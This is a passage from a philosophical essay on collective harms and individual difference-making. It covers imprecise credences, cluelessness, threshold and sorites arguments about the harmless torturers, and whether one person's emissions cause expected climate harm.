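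Another proposal is that acting narrows your range of probabilities, so that refusing bet A commits you to thinking H likely enough to accept bet B. Elga objects that a person who puts on a rain poncho would then have to become more confident of rain, although wearing one is no evidence about the weather. He also rejects the idea that you should stick to a plan or judge your choices as a sequence. In his example, Sally cares only about money. Refusing bet B has the same financial consequences for her whether or not she was offered bet A earlier, so he doesn't see how that offer could change what it is rational for her to do now. He concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities.

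Several replies have weakened this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that the rule has strange results in other cases, and they would let people refuse both. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Sarah Moss treats our mixed intuitions about choices made over time as evidence for imprecise credences. One can also accept imprecise credences without having a good rule for acting on them. If they had to be rejected for lack of such a rule, an argument like Elga's would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong.

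Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't settle what to do about a threshold, because he says that the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability. One person could choose 1 in a billion and stay at home while another chose 1 in 100,000 and went to work, without either being irrational. Elga's argument would still require each of them to be consistent from one choice to the next.

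His bets also differ from a group's contributions because one person controls the outcome. The bettor can collect the $5 by taking both bets, so it is hard to see what excuse he has for missing it, whereas a member of the group can't make the other 99,999 people contribute.

### What modest assumptions settle

The three rules disagree only when the value of a day's work falls within the range of expected benefits. If preventing the catastrophe were worth more than a billion days' work instead of a million, even a 1 in a billion chance would justify a day's work. All three rules would then require it, so the person could decide without having a single probability.

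Weak assumptions about the gap can also narrow the range, as they do in Ord's argument about elections. Suppose the person deciding about a day's work accepts two claims about the others' 7,000 days:

- There is at least a 5 percent chance that they will fall short by no more than 10,000 days.
- Within that range, larger shortfalls are no more likely than smaller ones.

Under every function that satisfies both, a shortfall of exactly one day has a probability of at least 5 percent divided by 10,000, or 1 in 200,000. A day's work then has an expected benefit of at least 5, and all three rules require him to do it. The even spread over logarithms passes this test because it gives a shortfall of that size a 6.4 percent chance, while the even spread over days fails because it gives a chance of only 1 in 100,000. So he only has to decide whether a near miss is a serious possibility, rather than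 choose among all possible functions.

Separate judgments can also limit the range. Someone might think there is a 70 percent chance that a catastrophe is possible and a 60 percent chance that current precautions would be too weak to stop one. If he doesn't know how the two are related, he can't put a single probability on both being true. But that probability must be at least 30 percent, because the two chances add up to 30 points more than 100 percent. It can't be more than 60 percent, because both can't be more likely than the second alone.

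Imprecise credences become useless if the range is unlimited. Someone whose probability for a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 100 percent will have the same range after any ordinary evidence, because a probability function that starts at 0 or 100 percent stays there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. If the range is instead 1 to 99 percent, an observation that is ten times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false raises the bottom of the range to 9 percent, and a second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to 50 percent. Someone who says that a threshold could be anywhere, and means that he rules out no probability function, therefore cannot learn where it is.

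Critics also ask why the set's limits should be exact when the probabilities inside it can't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that any model of belief simplifies, and that we should add complexity only as far as the problem requires. That is reasonable when moving the limits doesn't affect what we should do. But if the range were 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 100,000, the work would be required, and lowering the bottom to 1 in 1.1 million would make it optional. The lower limit would then be as hard to defend as a single probability.

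### Doubt about size and doubt about direction

In all these examples a contribution either helps or does nothing, and the doubt is about how much it helps. A contribution that required no sacrifice would therefore be worth making under every function. Philosophers who write about cluelessness, our inability to weigh the unknown effects of what we do, raise the deeper doubt that we often can't tell whether an act does more good than harm.

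Mogensen illustrates this with the story of Johann Kühberger, who as a boy is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Most acts have less dramatic results, but their effects also continue far into the future, where nobody can trace them. A common answer is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, and therefore cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks this fails when there are real but conflicting reasons to expect effects in particular directions. Giving people bed nets against malaria saves lives, but it isn't clear whether this might make the future population larger or smaller, or whether a larger population would be good. Private funding of the nets may also affect local politics in ways that are hard to measure.

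Mogensen combines this with maximality and concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good needn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes the nets, to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. Each might be better under some function in the set, so neither choice is ruled out. He argues that we lack a convincing decision theory that avoids this result while taking the depth of our uncertainty seriously, though he doesn't claim that maximality is correct.

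The obvious alternative is to make the best estimate you can and act on it. Greaves, quoted in Gregory Lewis's *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), allows that this may be the right response. Mogensen calls it naive. DiGiovanni, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), is more pessimistic still. He extends expected value to account for the many possible futures we haven't thought of, and argues that we then can't compare the overall consequences of different strategies. The question is open enough that Tremlett and Aldred, in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive criticism of DiGiovanni's argument.

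These conclusions require doubt about whether an act helps or harms, not just about where the threshold lies. If an act's expected benefit is between 0.001 and 10, large enough stakes or a low enough cost would make it worth doing under every probability function. If its expected effect is between −5 and 10, multiplying the stakes by a thousand widens the range to between −5,000 and 10,000, so whether the act is worth doing still depends on the function, even if the act is free. Someone adding a sandbag to a flood wall doesn't have to worry much that it will do harm, even if he has little idea how high the flood will be. Mogensen's and DiGiovanni's arguments therefore apply to a contribution only if there is some reason to think it could make things worse, as safety work sometimes might. In that case the group loses its certainty too, because it is no longer better under every function for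 everyone to contribute than for nobody to.

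## The view that some harms have no step for one act to cross

Apart from Hedden's infinitely many switches, every harm discussed so far has at least one point at which another contribution makes the outcome worse. The disagreement was about where that point is and how likely any one person's contribution is to fall there. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that some collective harms may have no such point, even with finitely many contributors. If so, a consequentialist could not count a small chance of a large effect against contributing.

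### Drops of water and harmless torturers

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, uses two cases from Parfit. In the first, ten thousand men lie in a desert, suffering from intense thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The water in the cart will be divided equally among the men. If most of the people pour in their pints, the suffering ends. But one pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share, no more than a drop, which seems too little to change how he feels.

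In the second case, a machine gives a victim electric shocks. Kagan's version has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different torturer. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when all of them are on. Each switch adds so little current that he can't tell whether it is on. Every torturer can therefore say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without him.

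Nefsky thinks the torturers act wrongly and that this needs explaining, but she doubts that the difference each one makes can explain it.

Parfit answered that a harm or benefit can be real even if it is too small to notice. A pint poured into the cart gives each of ten thousand men a tiny benefit, and together these could equal the benefit of a whole pint to one man. Kagan allows that some harms may work like this, but not pain, because he finds it hard to see how pain could be worse without feeling worse. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) calls this assumption, that only perceptible differences in harm matter morally, the perceptibility principle. If the principle is true and no switch makes a perceptible difference, the expected harm from flipping a switch is zero.

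### Kagan's proof and the heap

Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. He asks us to imagine how the victim would answer "Are you in pain?" with different numbers of switches on.

1. With no switches on, the victim answers no.
2. Suppose he can never perceive the difference that one more switch makes. He must then give the same answer after each switch as before it.
3. He therefore answers no with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand.
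4. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony, and answers yes.

The supposition in step 2 must be false, so at least one switch changes how he feels. Kagan concludes that all collective action problems of this kind are triggering cases.

The change may be very slight. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. An experimenter would need roughly 15,000 reports from each state to have a good chance of detecting that difference, so a single comparison would probably not reveal it.

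Kagan adds that two states that seem the same when compared directly might turn out to differ when each is compared with a third. For example, suppose each switch adds 0.1 points of pain, and the victim can tell two states apart only if they differ by at least 5 points. He can't tell 49 switches from 50, but he can tell 50 from none, which he can't do with 49.

Nefsky objects that Kagan's proof has the same form as the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to an ancient puzzle about vague words such as "heap" and "bald". One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make a heap, so it seems to follow that no amount of wheat is a heap. The premises look true and the reasoning valid, but the conclusion is absurd. As Gunnemyr explains, Nefsky thinks Kagan treats such a puzzle as a simple refutation. The same method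 would prove that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. Nefsky also doubts that the victim's answers reliably show what he feels.

Kagan anticipated the comparison. He points out in a footnote that the premise of the heap puzzle is only that one grain never makes a heap, not that it never makes a perceptible difference. But his proof uses a yes-or-no question about whether someone is in pain, which is just as vague as whether something is a heap.

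Gunnemyr tries to settle the matter by asking what three leading theories of vagueness imply:

- On the epistemic view, "in pain" has an exact boundary, but we can't know where it is.
- In three-valued logic, borderline statements are neither true nor false but indefinite. There are then two boundaries, one where "he is in pain" stops being false and another where it becomes true.
- According to supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Every precise definition of "in pain" has a boundary somewhere, so it is true that there is a boundary, although no particular switch marks it.

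All three theories therefore imply a sharp boundary between being in pain and not being in pain. This supports Kagan's view less than it seems to, because the boundary may come from how we use the words "in pain", and the victim may feel no change when he crosses it.

Kagan could drop the question about being in pain and argue only from what the victim can perceive. He would then have to assume that a victim who can't tell any state from the next can't tell the first from the last. Most philosophers reject this assumption, and the five-point example shows why. The victim can't tell 0 switches from 30, or 30 from 60, but can tell 0 from 60. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, also doubts that there is always a third state that would reveal the difference.

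### Exactly as painful

Hedden agrees with Kagan's conclusion about the torturers but thinks it needs a better argument. He argues that the relation "exactly as painful as" is transitive: if A is exactly as painful as B, and B as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. So if every state were exactly as painful as the one before, the thousandth would be exactly as painful as the first. It isn't, so at least one switch must change how much pain the victim is in.

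This argument avoids the heap puzzle because it concerns how much pain there is, not whether the victim counts as being in pain. Similarly, we can agree that every grain makes a pile bigger without being able to say which grain makes it a heap.

Hedden doesn't think it matters whether the victim can detect the change. We wouldn't say that two objects are equally hot just because a thermometer gives the same reading for both. He also imagines an animal that feels different amounts of pain but can't make judgments about them. It can't tell any two of its pains apart, but severe pain is still worse for it than slight pain. This is a strong reason to reject the perceptibility principle, at least if the principle requires the victim to be able to notice the difference.

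The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned whether comparisons like these are always transitive. Suppose we call one person "larger" than another if the first is heavier or taller. Ann could then be larger than Bob because she is heavier, and Bob larger than Carl because he is taller, even though Carl is both heavier and taller than Ann. Hedden answers that "larger" doesn't work this way in English, but he admits the dispute is hard to settle.

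Hedden's argument also applies to harms other than pain. Nefsky describes two poor communities with equal claims to a large supply of water, and says that giving one of them a few more drops wouldn't make the division any less fair. Hedden replies that "exactly as fair as" is transitive too, so if moving enough drops makes the division less fair, moving some particular drop must change how fair it is.

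### Vague words and graded harms

Nefsky suggests that Kagan's fishing village may also have no exact threshold, because there may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell replies that only our description is vague. We are unsure when to stop calling the population healthy, but each fish has a definite number of offspring. If the population's health is a matter of degree, then each fish taken, or every few fish, leaves it slightly less able to recover.

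Chappell argues more generally that vagueness belongs to our descriptions, while what matters morally is the world they describe. A reader objected that rough equality might matter even if exact equality doesn't, and that perhaps only noticeable increases in pain matter. Chappell found the equality example more persuasive than the others, but thought that each move away from equality might still be slightly unfair. He also answered that someone with poor introspection or memory could suffer a large increase in pain without reporting it. Hedden needs a weaker premise than Chappell's, since he can allow that vague facts matter as long as the more precise facts beneath them matter too.

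Nefsky has another argument that doesn't depend on pain. In it, a meter registers only whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is within the meter's margin of error, a mechanical or environmental disturbance could make it register one kilovolt at any moment. When it does, we can't say that the last nanovolt was necessary. Chappell accepts this, but points out that an earlier nanovolt may have been. Given the disturbance at that moment, some voltage must be the lowest at which the meter would have changed. The same distinction came up with Kagan's butcher. The disturbances spread the meter's jump over many nanovolts without removing it, as recounts do in a close election.

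Nefsky has also argued that the differences may be too small to explain what is wrong with the torturers' acts. Suppose flipping a switch has an expected harm of a fifth of a barely perceptible increase in pain, and each torturer gets a back massage for flipping one. Each massage might seem to outweigh the pain its torturer adds. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell replies that even slight pain, if it lasted for decades, could outweigh a massage. And if each massage does outweigh the added pain, then all the massages together outweigh all the pain. The example then raises the familiar question of whether many small pleasures can justify one person's agony, and that question would arise even if a single torturer controlled every switch.

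### When no outcome is worse than the one before

Hedden sees a gap in his own argument. It shows that some act must leave the outcome not exactly as good as before, but such an outcome isn't always worse. For example, a job in philosophy might be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and adding $100 to the philosophy salary might still not make it the better job. The two jobs can't have been exactly equal, because then the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better. Philosophers say that such options are on a par.

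Hedden changes the torture case to include parity. As more people flip their switches, the pain grows more intense and alternates between throbbing and burning. Each state is on a par with the next, because the pain is slightly more intense but also different in kind. No single flip makes things worse, but the outcome is much worse if everyone flips than if nobody does. He thinks climate change may be similar, because a small increase in emissions might harm some people and benefit others, with no precise way to weigh the effects.

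He shows that a consequentialist can still condemn flipping by using a rule called Prospectism. The rule permits an act only if it has the highest expected value under at least one assignment of exact values to the outcomes. Each assignment must preserve the clear judgments about which outcomes are better. Prospectism is E-admissibility with a set of value functions instead of a set of probability functions.

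The table gives an example with you and three other people. In one column, burning pain counts as 1.5 points milder than throbbing pain of the same intensity, and in the other it counts as 1.5 points worse.

| Others who flip | What your switch changes | Harm added if burning is milder | Harm added if burning is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Throbbing 1 to burning 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Burning 2 to throbbing 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
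| 2 | Throbbing 3 to burning 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Burning 4 to throbbing 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

If you know exactly how many others will flip, one of the columns always favours flipping, so Prospectism permits it. If all four possible numbers are equally likely, flipping adds 1 point of expected harm in both columns, so Prospectism forbids it. In that case, flipping doesn't change the probability of any intermediate outcome. With n people, it only replaces a 1/n chance of the best outcome with a 1/n chance of the worst.

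Hedden proves this only for equal probabilities and says that other cases depend on the details. In this example, flipping is forbidden even with much less uncertainty, whenever the chance that an even number of others flip is between one sixth and five sixths. In a large group, almost anyone who doesn't know the exact number would meet that condition, for the same reason that a customer unsure of the day's sales can't tell how close the butcher is to ordering another crate.

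This reasoning implies that the original torturers also act wrongly, even if Nefsky has described their case correctly, provided that every number of other torturers is equally likely. Flipping a switch then replaces a one in a thousand chance of no pain with a one in a thousand chance of agony, and leaves all the other chances unchanged.

Under a rival to prospectism, which the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls LINK, you aren't required to choose either of two options if you are certain that neither will bring about a better outcome than the other. LINK therefore lets everyone flip in the parity case. Hedden admits that it seems odd to forbid an act that you know won't make things worse. But LINK also has an odd result. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prizes, on a par with each other, goes in which of two boxes, and there is a $5 note on the left box. Both boxes offer the same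 chances of each prize, so it seems you should take the left one, but LINK doesn't require you to. Hedden doesn't claim to have settled which rule is right.

### Reasons that don't require a difference

Some philosophers still reject the appeal to expected effects. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls it untenable for the reasons Nefsky gives. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* argues that we have reason to avoid making a harm more secure, even if our acts don't determine whether it happens or change its probability in any straightforward way.

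Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided its causal role isn't superfluous. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, discuss her example of a vending machine that sells $4 granola bars and gives no change. Two people can put in $5 and $10 to feed starving hikers, while a third has only a quarter, which wouldn't buy anything more. The first two have strong reasons to contribute, and the third has little or none. Nye and colleagues argue that any such view must also make the strength of a reason proportional to the expected benefit, because otherwise we couldn't use it to decide whether to spend an evening organising a union or arguing with strangers online.

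### What this means for smooth harm functions

A smooth harm function has no jumps, so there is no threshold to find. The dispute is about whether the tiny amount of harm it assigns to each contribution matters morally. Anyone who uses such a function rejects Nefsky's description of the case, because the marginal effects add up to the total harm and so can't all be zero. Parity requires a set of functions rather than one, but the marginal effects in each function still add up to its total.

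Her objection is therefore strongest for harms that consist in how people feel, or in falling short of a vague standard such as rough equality, and much weaker for harms we can count. Suppose ten million tonnes of a pollutant cause 10,000 deaths. Each tonne then causes an average of 0.001 deaths, even if nobody could feel the effect of one tonne and no exact boundary separates the healthy from the sick.

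How much good one more pint does for the men in the desert depends on how drinking relieves their thirst. If relief increases in proportion to the water they drink, the extra pint does as much good in total as a whole pint would do for one man. The total is the same if each man feels better only after every hundred drops and the men are at different points between steps, because about a hundred of them would each feel a hundredth of the full relief. But if no man's relief changes in a way that matters, the extra pint does no good. Better evidence about the threshold could resolve the dispute over Richard's T-shirts. In the desert case, people could agree on how much each man drinks and on everything he would report, and still disagree about whether one drop benefits him.

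## How one person's emissions relate to climate damage

Much of the damage from climate change consists of floods, failed harvests and deaths, which people can count, so vagueness matters less here than it did for the thirsty men in the desert. Whether one person adds to that damage depends on a chain of causes that runs from the fuel he burns to the temperature of the planet, and then to particular storms and droughts. Some effects in this chain change continuously with their causes, while others change only when a threshold is crossed.

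There can be a threshold between a person's choice and the emissions it causes. A driver emits carbon dioxide whenever he burns petrol, but a plane usually flies whether or not a given passenger buys a ticket. Asker and Stefánsson point out in *Climate Change and Decision Theory* that one fewer ticket sold might still lead an airline to drop a route, much as one fewer chicken sold might lead a butcher to order one fewer crate. Once emitted, the gas mixes around the globe, so a tonne has much the same effect wherever it came from.

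### From emissions to warming

The link between emissions and temperature is the smoothest. The *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At the best estimate, one tonne warms the planet by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree.

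That range reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, which is how much a tonne warms the planet. It is no reason to think that some tonnes cause warming and others don't.

### From warming to damage

Damage probably rises faster than temperature. Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, quotes the formula from DICE, an influential economic model of climate change by William Nordhaus:

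D = aT + bT²

Here T is warming above the pre-industrial level, and a and b are constants. The model then takes the damage to be D/(1 + D), which is close to D when D is small.

If a is zero, only the squared term counts, so the first degree of warming adds b to D and the second adds 3b. At any temperature, a little more warming does twice as much damage per degree as the average so far. Since warming is nearly proportional to emissions, one more tonne also does about twice the damage of the average tonne. The real ratio could be higher or lower, but Cullity notes in *Climate harms* (2019) that the IPCC also expects the second degree to do more harm than the first.

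If damage rises with the square of warming, the next tonne of carbon dioxide should do more harm than the average one. Chappell argues in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* that one more molecule does exactly the average expected harm because we can't know how many are already there. But scientists measure the concentration of carbon dioxide, and Cullity puts its rise since the start of the industrial era at about 120 parts per million. A tonne emitted now will also still be warming the planet when the planet is hotter. With squared damage, the same tiny amount of extra warming does twice as much harm per year at 3°C of warming as at 1.5°C.

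DICE can't tell us whether damage has jumps, because Nordhaus gave it a formula without any.

### Tipping elements

Large jumps could come from tipping elements, which are large parts of the Earth system that a small disturbance can switch into a different state. In October 2025, the University of Exeter and its partners published the second Global Tipping Points Report, which concludes that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point. The report's central estimate of that tipping point is 1.2°C of warming, and IFLScience's *Earth Breaches Its First Climate Tipping Point* gives the range as 1 to 1.5°C. The Potsdam Institute's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* puts current warming at about 1.3 to 1.4°C.

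The ranges for other tipping elements are less exact. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* reports with high confidence that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have tipping points, and says they have been at risk since warming reached 1°C, if not earlier. The Potsdam Institute says both ice sheets, land permafrost and an Atlantic current system called the subpolar gyre may tip just above 1.5°C.

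How much one tonne matters to a tipping element depends on the planet's peak warming, which everyone's emissions before the peak help to determine. Suppose the reefs have a single threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1.5°C. If warming peaks within that range, one more tonne has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of pushing it past the threshold. If warming peaks above 1.5°C, as now looks likely, the extra tonne can affect only when the reefs tip, not whether they do. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* warns that warming may reach 1.5°C within ten years, and gives the reefs a more than 99 percent chance of tipping even if warming stops there.

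The reefs are therefore becoming like the fishing village after 70 people have each taken an extra fish. The ice sheets are different because their thresholds may well be close to peak warming.

Real reefs don't all have the same threshold. The report projects that small refuges will survive, and it describes regional rather than global tipping points for glaciers and permafrost. A change that looks like one large step at the global scale may be many smaller steps, some of them far apart.

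### Many steps in unknown places

The smallest thresholds for climate harm are local. Howard Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, quotes Broome's example of a storm that does harm only if the water rises above the flood defences. More greenhouse gas means slightly more rain, but whether one person's emissions cause a flood on a particular occasion is a matter of chance. The gas stays in the air for centuries, though, and there will be a huge number of such occasions in that time.

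As a simplified example of how steps like these combine, suppose climate change could do 100 units of harm, divided into equal steps. Each step's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3°C of warming, independently of the others. The table shows what happens if warming peaks at 2°C instead of 1.99°C. On the IPCC's best estimate, emitting about 22 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide causes that much extra warming.

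| Number of steps | Harm per step | Chance that the extra 0.01°C crosses a step | Expected extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.5 |

The expected extra harm is the same in every row. With one step, it comes from a small chance of disaster, and with 10,000 steps, it is close to the harm that will actually occur. In each case, expected harm rises in a straight line between 1 and 3°C, although actual harm rises in steps. If thresholds were more common at higher temperatures, the line would curve upwards but still wouldn't jump.

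This result holds even if the thresholds aren't independent. Suppose all 100 depend on some fact about the oceans and lie at the same temperature, so that crossing it causes 100 units of harm at once. Expected values add even when the events are connected, so a person who doesn't know that temperature should still expect 0.5 units of harm from the extra 0.01°C.

The expected curve would jump only if someone knew a threshold's exact position. Even the range for the reefs' threshold is half a degree wide, about a trillion times the warming from one tonne. The T-shirt seller's customers knew that sales would almost certainly stay well below 18,000, but nobody has comparable evidence that warming will peak safely away from every tipping point and flood wall.

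### Whether a Sunday drive does harm

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, argue that morality doesn't require us to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas just for fun. Their example is joyguzzling, or going for a pleasure drive in a car that burns a lot of fuel. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018), they allow that staying at home may be the better or more virtuous choice. But they think anyone trying to connect a single drive with harm must deal with the "fiendish complexity" of the causes in between.

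Cullity thinks harm from climate change either rises in steps or jumps up and down unpredictably, and that one person's emissions have an expected harm in both cases. Deaths are discrete, and a warmer world has extra storms and epidemics, not just slightly stronger versions of the same ones. Even where damage is gradual, as when people have to walk further for water, he denies that a person's annual emissions make everyone walk a two-billionth further. He rejects the smooth picture, in which every molecule warms the planet slightly and every slight warming affects people slightly. He thinks people who accept it may be tempted to deny that individuals do harm, because an effect too small to notice can seem harmless.

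He is right about actual harm, but expected harm can still follow a smooth curve, as in the table. A small expected harm on that curve means a small chance of a real flood or death, not a tiny fraction of one.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that climate harm is an emergent property, which, like the sliminess of oil, belongs to a large collection of molecules and not to any one of them. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* replies that adding one member to a collection can still change whether it has such a property. For example, fewer than 275 water molecules can't form the crystal structure of ice, so adding the 275th can make that structure possible.

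Their argument about timing is harder to answer. Other people emit all the time, so if you stay at home instead of driving, their emissions will raise the concentration to the same level a fraction of a second later. The world emits about 36 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1,140 tonnes a second. A 40-kilometre drive emits about 14 kilograms, according to an estimate Nye cites, so it makes the atmosphere reach each concentration about 12 millionths of a second earlier.

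Asker and Stefánsson answer that the gas stays in the air for 300 to 1,000 years, keeping the concentration slightly higher throughout that time than it would have been without the drive. They compare curves of concentration over time with and without the drive. The gap between the curves is tiny at any moment, but the effect of the drive depends on the whole area between them.

Suppose deaths from climate change rise steadily from zero to a million a year over the next century. A year of the world's emissions would bring the whole curve forward by a year, adding a million deaths over the century. The drive would bring it forward by 12 millionths of a second, adding about 0.0000004 deaths. That is the drive's share of the million, so it does harm even though it only changes the timing.

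The timing argument works better for a loss that happens once and will happen anyway. If an ice sheet is going to collapse whatever people do, it hardly matters whether the collapse starts 12 millionths of a second earlier. The drive matters only if warming peaks so close to the threshold that the ice sheet would have survived had the drive not happened. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, accepts that this is possible but thinks it highly unlikely. The formula for a single step already accounts for how unlikely it is.

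### A chaotic atmosphere

Broome gives a different reason for thinking that a drive makes a difference. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can grow until it changes the weather everywhere. In passages that Bakshi quotes, Broome says that if you go joyguzzling on Sunday, the world's weather will be entirely different in a few decades. He says typhoons will form at other times and places and different people will catch cholera, which will change who lives and who dies. Broome thinks your drive is about as likely to do good as harm, but he still concludes in *Against Denialism* that it certainly does expected harm.

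Chaos alone isn't enough to establish this, because a walk in the park disturbs the air too. The conclusion also depends on the predictable effect of emissions on climate. Broome explains in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* that climate, which is weather averaged over a long period, is much easier to predict than weather, and that simulations clearly link higher emissions to higher average temperatures. A drive therefore changes the weather unpredictably, which is as likely to save people as to kill them, but it also slightly increases the amount of dangerous weather.

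Suppose the reshuffling is equally likely to cause or prevent 1,000 deaths, and the extra warming adds 0.0000004 expected deaths. The drive then has almost exactly a 50 percent chance of saving lives, but it still increases expected deaths by 0.0000004. Nefsky is right that the random effects cancel out, and Asker and Stefánsson are right that the drive is still more likely to cause harmful weather than to prevent it, because the extra gas remains in the air.

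Distinguishing these effects also answers some of Bakshi's objections to Broome. One is that people breathe out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so Broome would have to say that we should skip a breath whenever we comfortably can. The usual reply is that plants recently took this carbon out of the air. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this reply because Broome cares only about expected harm. But the reply does concern expected harm, because if breathing adds almost no carbon to the air over the whole cycle, only the random reshuffling remains, and it has no expected harm.

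Bakshi also argues that Broome must condemn both driving and staying at home, because either choice changes the weather. But the expected harm of driving is measured against staying at home, and although both change the weather unpredictably, only driving adds fossil carbon.

Bakshi's objection about offsetting is stronger. Broome says that a person who emits a tonne and removes a tonne does no harm by his emissions. Bakshi replies that removing other molecules later won't undo the changes those emissions made to the weather, so people may still die who would otherwise have lived. Offsetting can reduce the expected harm to zero, but it can't guarantee that nobody is worse off. This matters because Broome recommends offsetting as a duty of justice, a way for each person to avoid harming others, and not only as a way to improve the overall outcome.

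Bakshi's most important criticism is that Broome relies on an average. Broome measures the expected harm of a drive by the social cost of carbon, economists' estimate of the damage done by one more tonne. In PAGE, a well-known model, economists calculate this by comparing two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of carbon and dividing the difference in damage by a billion. Someone who denies that individuals do harm can accept the result for the billion tonnes and still deny that one drive causes any of that damage.

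Uncertainty about the thresholds justifies dividing the expected harm from a billion tonnes of carbon by a billion to estimate the harm from one. A billion tonnes of carbon make about 3.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, which warm the planet by about 0.0017°C. The range for the reefs' threshold is about 300 times as wide. Unless someone knows where thresholds lie to within a couple of thousandths of a degree, expected harm rises in a nearly straight line across the billion tonnes, so each tonne adds nearly the same amount. Isaacs and colleagues defended a similar step from a million chickens to one. The result is an estimate of what an extra tonne does, so it doesn't depend on dividing up responsibility for climate change, which Bakshi thinks would be a mistake.

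### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky argues that even if a single drive has an expected harm, this can't properly explain our obligations. She imagines two people. Ms. Lavish has a heated indoor pool, often flies on holiday, and takes her SUV for a scenic drive most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and mainly walks, cycles or takes public transport, but occasionally drives to the woods to hike.

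Nefsky supposes that one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips produce the same emissions and pleasure, so they have the same expected value. If the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, neither woman does anything wrong, and Lavish may continue as she is. If the expected harm does outweigh the pleasure, Green acts wrongly every time she drives to the woods. Nefsky finds both results implausible.

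A defender of expected value might reply that Lavish does more wrong because she drives more often. Nefsky answers that Green's occasional trip still doesn't seem wrong at all. Saying that a rare treat gives more pleasure won't always help either, because Lavish might enjoy her familiar route more each week.

This problem is harder to avoid because the expected harm curve is nearly straight. Harm depends on the world's total emissions, and one person's lifetime emissions are far too small to move that total to a noticeably steeper part of the curve. Lavish's fiftieth drive therefore does about as much expected harm as Green's first, though it would do more if harm rose steeply with each person's own emissions. Fifty drives do about fifty times the expected harm of one, so if each drive is worth its expected harm, all fifty together are too.

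Venkatesh reports that Broome puts the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at about $1. Many people would value a pleasant afternoon's drive at more than that, in which case expected value permits both women to go. But Lavish couldn't defend herself by saying that such small harms don't count. If they didn't count, Hiller points out in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, someone could drive across the United States with a clear conscience by planning the journey as a series of short trips between towns.

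Nefsky suggests that we have an imperfect obligation to keep our emissions low enough over time. Green can meet this obligation and still drive to the woods, while Lavish's way of life violates it, even if no single drive is wrong. Nefsky doesn't expect this to persuade someone who already thinks that expected value determines what we should do. Her objection also doesn't change the estimate of expected harm, since a person could accept that each drive does $1 of harm and still think that Green has done her part and Lavish hasn't.

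### Emissions that would happen anyway

The discussion so far has assumed that saving a tonne of emissions leaves a tonne less in the air. Venkatesh argues that this is often wrong because of pre-emption, where other people emit what you don't. In those cases, saving a tonne doesn't reduce the harm, whatever the shape of the harm function.

He describes two ways this could happen. The first is that the supply of fossil fuel is finite, and if people will eventually burn all of it, someone else will burn the fuel you leave unused. The peak in carbon dioxide would then depend only on how much fuel there was to begin with. The second is a cap-and-trade scheme, in which a government issues a limited number of permits to emit and firms buy and sell them. If you use less electricity, your supplier needs fewer permits, and other firms can buy the spare ones and emit what you saved.

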